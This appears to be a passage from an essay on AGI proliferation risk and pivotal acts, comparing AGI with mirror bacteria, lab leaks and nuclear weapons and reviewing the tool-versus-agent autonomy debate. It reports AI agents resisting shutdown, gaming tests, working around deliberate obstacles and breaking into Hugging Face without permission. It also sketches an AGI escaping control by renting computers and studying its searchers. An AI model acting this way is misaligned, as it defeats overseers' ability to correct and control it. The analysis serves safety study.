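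Outside the body, mirror bacteria would find less food. Much of what ordinary bacteria eat would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, which would have to live largely on nutrients with no handedness, such as glycerol. They would also have far fewer natural enemies. Viruses called phages kill more bacteria than anything else does, and a phage could not reproduce in a mirror cell. If ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day and lose half their number every day, their population stays level. A population of mirror bacteria that took two days to double but lost only a tenth of its number each day would still grow by 27 percent a day.

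Ring vaccination would do little, because infected people might not be recognizable at first, and animals, soil and water could all harbor the bacteria and start new infections. Some existing antibiotics should still work, because their effect does not depend on handedness, but antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to clear the remaining bacteria. Cooper and Sweere call control in the wild "close to hopeless". Engineered mirror phages, for example, could reduce the bacteria in a confined area, but in a well-mixed population the phages would die off as the bacteria became scarce, and the surviving bacteria would then multiply again.

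All this is inference from the behavior of single molecules, because no mirror bacterium exists to study. Cooper also signed the original warning, and Sweere works for a fund set up to promote discussion of the risk, so their primer is not an independent check. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, are a little less pessimistic about immunity. The anthrax bacterium has a natural coat of mirror-form amino acids, and a vaccine made from that material produced antibodies, so they consider mammals "not completely defenseless". They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist among the roughly 99 percent of microbes that nobody can grow in a laboratory, in which case the living world may be able to cope with them. They have no evidence of this, and they still conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

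If the warning is right, a single failure involving mirror bacteria would be enough for global disaster, which satisfies premise 3 without any strategic agency. Even if the warning is only partly right, a defender of the argument can't say that a replicator must be able to plan before it threatens the whole world.

### What scientists and governments have decided

In 2019 the U.S. National Science Foundation gave two universities a total of nearly $4 million to work toward mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Two of the scientists behind the warning later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless future research convincingly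 shows that it would not pose severe risks. A German government advisory committee on biological safety supported the warning's key findings that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

The firmest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Issued on July 20, it bans federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms in the ban. Preventing companies or foundations from paying for such work would take further legislation. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, although a government group is to monitor what AI makes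 possible in biology.

Not everyone has given up the goal of making mirror life. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a speaker who listed its advantages, including new drugs and materials, and estimated their economic value. How soon mirror life could be made may matter more than this dissent. Adamala and colleagues put the first mirror organism at least a decade away. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, cite similar estimates, but add that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion, possibly with help from AI, might produce one sooner.

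Mirror life gives critics of pivotal acts a better example than the bomb. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, written for the research organization RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) accept premises similar to several in the proliferation argument. They accept that the materials and skills are spread around the world, that any maker could endanger everyone, and that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when defense becomes impossible. Yet they favor shared restraint over having one country get there first and stop the rest. They want the United States to work with China on that restraint and to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so.

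A defender can reply that the incentives differ. A mirror bacterium would give its first maker no means of stopping anyone else, and the useful mirror molecules can be made without it. Cuéllar and colleagues contrast this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. AGI is expected to bring its owners both profit and power, so restraint would be much harder to maintain. This is a serious reply, but it depends on what people want from AGI, not on whether AGI can copy itself or make plans.

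### Differences of kind and of degree

An AI that plans can try several routes at once, and one of them could be a pathogen. In *AGI Ruin*, an AGI persuades people to mix proteins for it, and an AI could get people to make a virus in much the same way. A sufficiently capable AI could therefore add a pathogen's strengths to its own. It would still need a laboratory, people or robots to work in it, and a working design. For mirror bacteria, it would also have to solve problems that biologists expect to take a decade or more, although an AI better than they are at research might need less time.

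A human attacker can supply the planning that a pathogen lacks. For example, an attacker could release a pathogen in fifty cities on the same day and overwhelm the teams who do ring vaccination. Such an attack would combine self-replication with strategic agency, at least at the start. But the attacker cannot steer the pathogen once it is spreading, whereas each copy of an AI agent can make its own plans.

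An engineered pathogen is more dangerous than an AI in some ways that defenders of the reply tend to overlook. It needs no electricity, chips or network, so it would keep spreading through a blackout that stopped every computer. Nobody can deter it or bargain with it, whereas a strategic AI may respond to threats and offers, though it might also agree to terms and break them later. An AI that depends on power stations also has a reason to keep their staff alive until it can do without them. A virus can't reason this way, but selection can have a similar effect. Myxoma virus evolved to spare some rabbits because those rabbits spread it further. A bacterium that also lives in soil and water would be under much less pressure to spare its hosts.

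Most of the differences between AI and pathogens are therefore matters of degree. Pathogens vary widely in how fast they copy themselves, how many possible hosts they have and how hard they are to remove. AI systems do too, so neither group is worse on every count. For example, a mirror bacterium might be harder to remove than any AI that still runs on machines people can unplug.

AGI differs in kind from an engineered pathogen in its ability to plan, but not in its ability to replicate itself. A pathogen cannot predict what health workers will do next and prepare for it, and making it faster, tougher or quicker to mutate would not change that. Showing that AGI is also more dangerous than a pathogen would take a separate argument about how well it plans.

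## Careless builders, bomb makers and laboratory accidents

Somebody has to build a misaligned AGI before it can plan anything. According to the proliferation argument, one of many builders will eventually do so, even if none of them wants a disaster. The number of people who could cause a disaster is therefore much larger than the number who want one.

### Malice and mistakes

In Bostrom's example of easily made nuclear bombs, the danger comes from the "apocalyptic residual", his term for the few people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Such people are rare, so a technology has to be widely available before one of them is likely to have it. One person with an easy recipe for an H-bomb could hardly build hundreds of bombs and deliver them to hundreds of cities, so the danger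 to civilization would come from hundreds of people each destroying one city.

A misaligned AGI could come from people with ordinary motives. Suppose five companies are able to build one. If one builder in a million would end the world on purpose, the chance that any of the five would is one in 200,000. If each has a 2 percent chance of making a fatal mistake, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but mistakes are far more common than a wish to destroy the world.

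A careless builder also has less work to do. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a beneficial superintelligence requires solving two problems, how to build it and how to align it, while a harmful one requires solving only the first. In a race, a team that neglects alignment may therefore finish ahead of a careful one. Miles Brundage, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

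Sensible people can behave like careless builders when they fear a rival. Bostrom imagines that calculations during the Second World War had shown a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take another ten years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might have gone ahead anyway because they feared that Hitler would. Bostrom groups this case with arms races because better coordination could have prevented it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a higher risk of existential catastrophe does not halt the race to AGI.

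Deliberate misuse is also a danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon warns that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons. An AGI would only have to follow their instructions to do this.

### A mistake with a bomb

A careless bomb maker first has to get plutonium or enriched uranium, and then somebody has to decide to set the bomb off. Even if the maker has miscalculated, the damage has a limit.

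The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows how large such a mistake can be. Physicists expected the bomb to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, because they assumed that only one of its two lithium isotopes would contribute. Both did, and it yielded 15 megatons, making it about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout poisoned people on downwind islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But the explosion ended within moments, and the physicists survived and could correct their calculations.

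Igniting the atmosphere would have had no such limit. The physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. Further calculations indicated that it would not happen, and the first nuclear test confirmed this in 1945. Bostrom considers it lucky that the physicists' error concerned lithium and not the atmosphere. If premise 3 is right that one failure is enough for global disaster, a mistake with AGI would be like igniting the atmosphere.

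### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk, 1979

Germ laboratories are a closer comparison, because a germ can escape without anyone deciding to release it. On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores drifted out of a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, and that the machines ran for several hours without it.

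Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed the facility. According to the National Security Archive, the biologist Matthew Meselson at first doubted the American account. He spent years trying to get independent scientists into the city and succeeded in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team worked from gravestones, autopsy notes, a list of compensated families and interviews with relatives.

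Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, placed 60 of 66 patients in a narrow zone about four kilometers long, downwind from the facility. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line as far as 50 kilometers away. The wind blew in that direction for most of April 2 and rarely did again that month. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin was quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause.

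Meselson and colleagues confirmed 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Soviet doctors had reported 64 deaths. Dhawan and colleagues cite witnesses' estimates of about 105 deaths and an estimate in an article of as many as a thousand.

Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80 percent of 59,000 eligible adults. This may have saved some people, since fatal cases took up to 43 days to appear, but the outbreak would have ended anyway. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so only people who had breathed in the spores were at risk. The size of the release therefore limited the harm, as with a bomb. Meselson and colleagues estimate that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped.

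### Influenza in 1977

In May 1977 an influenza virus appeared in northeast China, reached the Soviet Union within months and then spread around the world. Its genes were nearly identical to those of strains from around 1950 that had since died out. Flu viruses change constantly, so this one had almost certainly been kept in a freezer since then.

The illness was mild and mostly affected people aged 26 or younger, because older people had been exposed to the virus before. At the U.S. Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, or 76 percent, fell ill in nine days. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly below that of ordinary seasonal flu. If the same rate held worldwide, about 200,000 people died. Published estimates vary widely, and one is as high as 700,000.

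Nobody has established how the virus got out. The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial or a mistake in vaccine development is the most likely explanation. The virus turned up in three places in China almost at once, which a single laboratory accident would not easily explain. Many samples also grew poorly at high temperatures, a typical sign of a virus deliberately weakened for a vaccine. A leading Chinese virologist told a colleague that vaccine trials had exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. Rozo and Gronvall consider a deliberate release unlikely but cannot rule it out.

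Dhawan and colleagues describe the cause more broadly as an accidental release during laboratory work. The difference matters for laboratory rules, but in both accounts people who were probably trying to prevent influenza caused a worldwide epidemic by mistake.

Health officials never stopped the virus, so one mistake caused illness for more than thirty years. The virus returned every year as a seasonal flu until a new strain displaced it after the 2009 pandemic. *Global Spatio-temporal Patterns of Influenza in the Post-pandemic Era* found no sign of an epidemic of the old strain after 2011.

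This weakens the claim that AGI differs from earlier technologies because a mistake alone could cause a disaster. That does distinguish AGI from bombs, but a mistake with a pathogen could also cause a disaster, so pointing to carelessness alone does not answer a critic who brings up biology.

The defender can answer that laboratory accidents have been survivable. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. The true number is probably higher, because governments can hide leaks, as the Soviet government did when it concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for thirteen years. Most escapes caused little harm. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing six times in 2003 and 2004. Quarantine and contact tracing helped end the only known chain of infections after three generations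 and one death.

### How a mistake with AGI could grow

The mistake with an AGI would happen in two stages. First, a company would train a system whose goals differ from the intended ones, and its tests would fail to reveal this. The company would then have to connect the system to other computers for it to do useful work as an agent, so nobody would need to choose to release it.

The break-ins of 2026 began with errors about as ordinary as a missing filter, such as the internet access that Anthropic had left open.

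After such an error with an AGI, the harm could grow in a way that neither the anthrax nor the influenza could. An AGI might earn money in its first week, rent computers with that money in the second, and use those computers in the third to study the people searching for it. Even if its builder understood it better than anyone, they might be unable to recall it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the possible harm as unbounded and global. No AI accident so far has grown like this, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within days.

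### At least one failure among many builders

Suppose there are N builders, and each has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given year. One builder avoids disaster with a chance of 1 − p. If the builders fail independently, all of them avoid it with a chance of (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Builders who each look fairly safe can be very dangerous together. If each of ten builders has an independent 2 percent chance of failing each year, the chance that at least one fails is about 18 percent in one year. Over ten years there are a hundred chances to fail, and the figure rises to about 87 percent.

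Researchers have long applied the same formula to germ laboratories, and the results depend heavily on p. Klotz (2015) calculated the chance that a dangerous pathogen would escape into the community from at least one of 30 laboratories within ten years. The result is 45 percent if the yearly chance per laboratory is 0.2 percent, a figure based on U.S. government data, but 0.03 percent if it is one in a million, a figure from an analysis by the virologist Ron Fouchier. These results differ by a factor of 1,500, and the formula cannot be used to determine which is closer to the truth.

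The formula also gives only the chance of the event that p describes. Klotz's p is the chance of an escape, and most escapes do not become epidemics. For AGI, p has to be the chance that a builder makes a misaligned system, the system gets out of control, and nobody stops it before it causes a global disaster. If the chances of those three steps were 20, 50 and 20 percent, p would be 2 percent. Evidence that companies often make mistakes is relevant to only some of those steps.

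A p of 2 percent a year is also much higher than most experts' views imply. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, cited in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the median respondent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Ten builders over ten years would create an overall risk of 5 percent if p were about 0.05 percent a year. Respondents may have expected fewer builders, or expected governments to step in, so the survey does not show that 2 percent is wrong, but anyone who uses that number needs to justify it.

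### What happens when the assumptions change

The table starts with ten builders, a p of 2 percent a year and a ten-year period, then changes one assumption at a time. The last row combines three changes.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one disaster in ten years |
|---|---|
| All builders fail independently at 2 percent a year | 87% |
| Alignment is either easy (p is zero) or hard (p is 4 percent), with even odds | 49% |
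| p halves every year | 33% |
| Only two of the ten builders have systems strong enough to matter | 33% |
| Defenders contain nine failures out of ten | 18% |
| All ten builders use the same method and fail together | 18% |
| p halves every year, only two builders matter, and defenders contain nine failures out of ten | 0.8% |

Builders are unlikely to fail independently, because they hire from the same pool, read the same papers and sometimes start from the same open-weight model. If they share a flaw, the chance of at least one disaster is lower than the formula gives, though more systems may fail at once.

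Shared flaws are a further problem for the proliferation argument. If ten builders fail independently, stopping nine of them cuts the ten-year risk from 87 percent to 18 percent. If all ten use the same method and fail together, stopping nine doesn't reduce the risk, because the remaining builder has the same flaw. The case for stopping the others therefore depends on their being likely to fail where the first builder succeeded.

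The value of p may fall as researchers learn to align systems. If it halves every year, the total risk stays at about 33 percent however long the builders continue. If it falls by only a tenth each year, the ten-year risk is still 73 percent. But p could also rise, because more capable systems may be harder to align or because less careful companies enter the field.

Builders also differ in p. If nine builders each have a yearly p of 0.1 percent and a careless tenth has a p of 10 percent, the combined risk is 10.8 percent a year. Without the careless builder it is 0.9 percent. Stopping that one builder would remove most of the risk and would be a much smaller task than stopping everyone, though it may be hard to know in advance which builder it is.

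Later builders would also face stronger defenses. The first AGI might meet defenders who have nothing comparable, but by the twentieth, companies and governments would have used similar systems for years to repair software and search for intruders. A small builder's AGI might do intellectual work as well as people do and still be too weak to overcome these defenses. N should therefore include only builders whose systems could defeat the defenses of their time. Those defenses might not hold, but counting every future builder as equally dangerous means assuming that they would fail.

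*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI brings several independent risks of catastrophe, which it defines as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and that these risks persist after somebody has built an aligned AGI. Developers might prevent misuse for years and then fail when the technology, the institutions or the people in charge change, so even the first to build an aligned AGI remains a possible source of catastrophe.

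The proliferation argument holds only if the total risk from the other builders stays high even as methods and defenses improve, and if much of that risk comes from mistakes that the first builder would not also make. The builders need not be identical or exactly independent, and p need not be 2 percent. The formula shows why the two conditions matter, but it is not evidence that they hold.

### Why only nine states have nuclear weapons

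The number of builders can also change. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and Bostrom notes that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Treaties helped limit the spread, but so did the difficulty of making fissile material, which remained very hard to produce even after the basic idea of a bomb was widely known.

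The table lists what made control possible and whether AI has anything similar.

| What limited the spread of bombs | AI chips, for training a new model | After somebody copies the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The key material is scarce and hard to make | Similar, since few companies can make the most advanced chips | Much weaker, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it |
| Every bomb needs its own material | Absent, since the same chips can train one model after another | Absent, since each copy of the file costs almost nothing |
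| Inspectors can find the plants and account for the material | Partly similar, since large data centers are visible but their work is not | Absent, since the file fits on a portable drive |
| Bomb-grade material has few civilian uses | Absent, since businesses everywhere use the chips | Absent |
| Governments respond to treaties, guarantees and threats | Similar for governments and large companies | Weak against people who download a file anonymously |

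Limiting access to chips therefore gives real control over who can train a leading model from scratch. That control weakens as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, whereas a bomb maker can reduce the amount of plutonium only so far before the bomb stops working.

Inspectors can notice when plutonium is stolen because less of it remains in the vault, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The copy keeps the original's goals, so copying an aligned model does not by itself produce a misaligned one. The danger comes from people who retrain the copy, which costs much less than training a new model and can undo the alignment by accident or on purpose.

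In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are closely mixed. To check compliance, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems easy to tell from civilian ones, for example through distinct hardware. This might help armies trust each other, but it would not help find a careless builder, who may well be making an ordinary commercial product.

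States also need a reason to keep an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers an uncontrolled race that carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, where winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating. It finds that a state would break the agreement only if it thought its chance of winning was above 74 percent. That figure follows if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, since 0.74 × 0.9 × 1.5 is about 1.

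The assumed value of winning matters more here than the assumed risk. With no risk of catastrophe, the threshold would fall only to 67 percent, but if winning were worth three times as much as cooperating, it would fall to 37 percent. States that believe AGI would give its owner lasting dominance could therefore be less willing to hold back, even if they take the danger seriously.

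## Is autonomy part of advanced AI, or a choice its makers make?

A builder's mistake is much easier to correct if the system does nothing until somebody asks it to. Since at least 2012, some researchers have argued that engineers can build very capable AI that works this way. If they are right, only some AGIs will act on their own, and the autonomy described in the reply to the critics is a choice by the makers rather than a property of all AGI. Their opponents answer that autonomy comes with capability, or follows so soon after it that the difference hardly matters.

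The two sides often talk past each other because they are answering different questions:

- Can a system be highly capable without having goals of its own?
- Will competition favor agents even if it can?
- Can anyone who has a model's weights turn a tool into an agent?

### Tools that report instead of acting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. His example, in a passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. It scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it.

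*Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's general description of how tools differ from agents. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the runner-up options, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and that a tool should be "our default picture" of AGI.

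Suppose somebody asks such a tool how to prevent human suffering. It might list two plans, one that kills everyone and one that cures all diseases, and the person would choose the cures. This works only if the tool's summary of each plan shows the harm. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern relays the researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that the summary might leave out the drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light.

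Yudkowsky made a similar point in his answer to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence because it will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have to trust the answer without any way to check it. *AGI Ruin*'s main example also involves a person, who mixes the proteins. A tool whose plans people carry out without understanding them could cause the same disaster as an agent.

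Yudkowsky also argued that the word "tool" hides a hard specification problem. He borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, so the answer is excellent by the system's own measure. The system did harm without being given any power to act, because its makers scored answers by what happened after people read them.

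These objections concern whether a tool would be safe. They don't show that a capable tool is impossible, and Yudkowsky left open the possibility that a planning system of this kind would turn out to be the best approach.

### Services and predictors

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes getting the abilities of an AGI from a large collection of services, each of which does a bounded task. In one of its main examples, a superb translator would benefit from knowing history, psychology and chemistry, but each job would still begin with one text and end with another. Training for quality and efficiency would direct that knowledge toward the text. Other services would design, train and test new ones, so the collection could grow to cover any task while each finished product stayed the same until its makers replaced it.

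The proposal is partly an answer to the instrumental convergence argument. Drexler accepts that a system has reason to survive and gather resources if its goal has no definite limit in scope or time. A translation system's task lasts seconds, so taking over a data center would not help with it.

He also writes that the plan could fail if people use the services to build a dangerous agent, or if linked services start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He considers it particularly difficult to deal with people who give an adaptive system an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible.

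Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a single general system that only predicts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. They think removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Having a goal, in their sense, means preferring one outcome to another. A program that estimates the chance of a storm from past weather has no preference, but it would have one if its makers counted each missed storm twice as heavily as each false alarm.

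Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. Another would answer questions by averaging over the plausible theories and reporting a probability, which is the only action the system could take. If half the weight were on theories in which a new drug is poisonous and half on theories in which it is harmless, the system would report a 50 percent chance that it is poisonous.

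Human writing is a difficult source for such a system, because a model that learns to imitate people may also pick up their drives, including the wish to stay alive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes turning most texts into records that someone made a claim. The system would learn from an article about a dangerous vaccine only that its writer called the vaccine dangerous. It would use all the evidence to estimate whether the claim is true.

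They would also never adjust the model according to the effects of its answers. The system might predict, for example, that publishing a forecast of a bank's collapse would cause a run on the bank. But its makers would never have rewarded it for self-fulfilling forecasts, so nothing in its training would push it toward causing the collapse. This removes the flaw in Yudkowsky's example of the patient.

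### How good the safety case is

The 2026 paper contains a proof that bounds the risk from training:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues sort untrained predictors, whose weights are still random, into groups with similar scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

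The proof takes only a few lines, and its result depends almost entirely on the two numbers, which nobody can compute in practice. To suggest why R should be tiny, the paper gives the example of a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To do severe harm to 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies for each of them, a total of 10,000 wrong judgments in the same direction. If 1 percent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

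Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the mistakes as independent. A network that had learned one false rule, such as that calm replies are harmless, could make all 10,000 mistakes together. R might still be small, but the example gives little reason to expect anything like 10^−20,000.

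No full-scale system exists to test. The paper lists what the conversion of texts into claims must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement from Bengio's nonprofit, presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors and was still building its predictor in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

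### What training on long tasks rewards

After a model has learned to predict text, the leading AI companies train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, and engineers adjust its weights to make successful behavior more likely. On long tasks, this training favors models that don't give up.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each step has a 2 percent chance of running into an obstacle, such as a missing file or a rejected password. An agent that stops at the first obstacle finishes 13 percent of the time. One that finds a way around nine obstacles in ten finishes 82 percent of the time. Training therefore strengthens the habit of working around obstacles. But some obstacles are deliberate, and a model learns to respect those only if its makers also penalize it for getting past them. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which some leading models resisted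 being shut down while a task was unfinished. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses the same problem in light of the 2026 break-ins, where agents kept looking for ways to pass a test.

Gwern goes further and argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. It can also refrain from acting, so with enough training the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

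That argument uses "action" very broadly. Gwern counts it as an action when a network gives more weight to some words of a sentence than to others, which a system can do without taking any unapproved step in the world. Experiments support the argument better, since a scientist who can run them learns faster than one who only reads. But Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor could work out which experiment would be most informative and leave people to run it. This would be slower, but the system could still be very capable.

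A highly capable system without goals of its own therefore looks possible. A language model trained only to predict text already has broad knowledge, and its training didn't reward it for causing outcomes in the world. It can still imitate a person who has goals. It is unknown whether such a system could match the best agents at long, original research, because nobody has built one at that level.

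### Whether competition favors agents

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisits what Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern expected. Karnofsky's prediction fitted rather well for a few years. The chatbots that became popular after 2022 could give some information on nearly every subject, but only when asked. The companies that made them then gave their models tools, trained them on long tasks and sold them as agents.

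Yudkowsky warned in 2012 that people notice the software that requires their approval and overlook the rest. A computer moves data around in memory without its owner's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input. Programmers include a person where the person's advice is worth the delay.

As AI gets faster, human review takes up a larger share of the time needed for a job. Suppose a job takes an AI an hour and its human reviewer another hour. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 66 minutes, 60 of them for review. Speeding up the AI further could save at most six minutes, while removing the reviewer would make the job eleven times faster. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, teams were increasingly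 losing because of human mistakes, sometimes as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree that requiring a person to approve every action rarely works, because the person either approves actions without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. But they regard this requirement as one extreme among many forms of control. A company can audit an agent before using it and monitor it afterwards. It can give the agent access only to what its task requires, install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit, and arrange its work so that people can undo it. For example, an agent could pay invoices all night if it could pay only known suppliers and had to stop at a daily total.

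Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. To show that the level does not depend on capability, they illustrate all five with the same model, tools and request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the U.S. economy.

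| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports on request | Plans the study and does most of it |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on some of the tasks | Edits the plan, does the other tasks and can take over any step |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the study, and asks for guidance | Answers questions and requests changes |
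| Approver | Works alone, and asks before risky steps or when stuck | Approves or refuses those steps |
| Observer | Works alone to the end | Can watch, and switch the agent off |

The number of tools an agent has is a separate choice from how closely it is supervised. As Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can use only a calculator might run all day without supervision, while one with access to a whole computer might check with its user constantly. Whether anyone can undo a step is also a separate matter. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a property of the action, so deleting the only copy of a file is equally final whether or not the user approved it.

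Other researchers tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which higher levels of autonomy arrive as AI advances. The two views are compatible if capability sets an upper limit and makers choose a level below it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a similar procedure, in which an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not settle how much it is allowed to do.

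A maker who permits a weak model little autonomy gets a system with little autonomy, but the maker of a strong model also has to make sure that the software around it can enforce that limit. OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to enter Hugging Face's systems even though nobody had permitted them to.

### How far people let agents run

Users have been moving toward less supervision. Measurements Anthropic published in February 2026 show that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have replaced approval in advance with watching and stepping in, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although this requires them to notice a problem in time.

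Agents can also work for days without help, with mixed results. In another test from 2026, researchers gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves but made little progress on the questions. They misjudged what counts as a publishable result, handled dead ends badly and drifted from their instructions. *Defining AI Agents* cites a 2025 statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is still true of agents that need no person at all, but it understates how much work agents now do between human decisions.

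Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to limit this trend, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. They give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo was cautious and prospered, while Uber sold its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture, and Cruise lost its license and then closed. They also give a counterexample in social media, where harms are hard to trace to a company's product and regulators acted slowly. Their analysis excludes military AI.

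The car companies, their customers and regulators could all learn from accidents. But buyers cannot punish a company for a rare disaster that has not happened yet, and premise 3 of the proliferation argument is that nobody would be left to do so afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism also depends on their view that AI will not become much more capable than people working with its help. If it does, the people who set the limits and watch the monitors may miss what matters. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

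Competition favors agents wherever speed or volume matters, and most AGIs will probably act for long stretches without approval. But the reply depends on a broader kind of autonomy. Customers want an agent that finishes the job they gave it and then stops. They have little use for one that keeps pursuing its own aims, and good commercial reasons to avoid it. The exceptions, as Drexler feared, are people who want a machine that makes money indefinitely.

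### How a harness turns a model into an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. A harness makes it an agent by repeating four steps:

1. Send the model a prompt that contains the goal, the available commands and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Read the command that the model writes in reply.
3. Run that command on a computer.
4. Add the result to the record and return to step 1.

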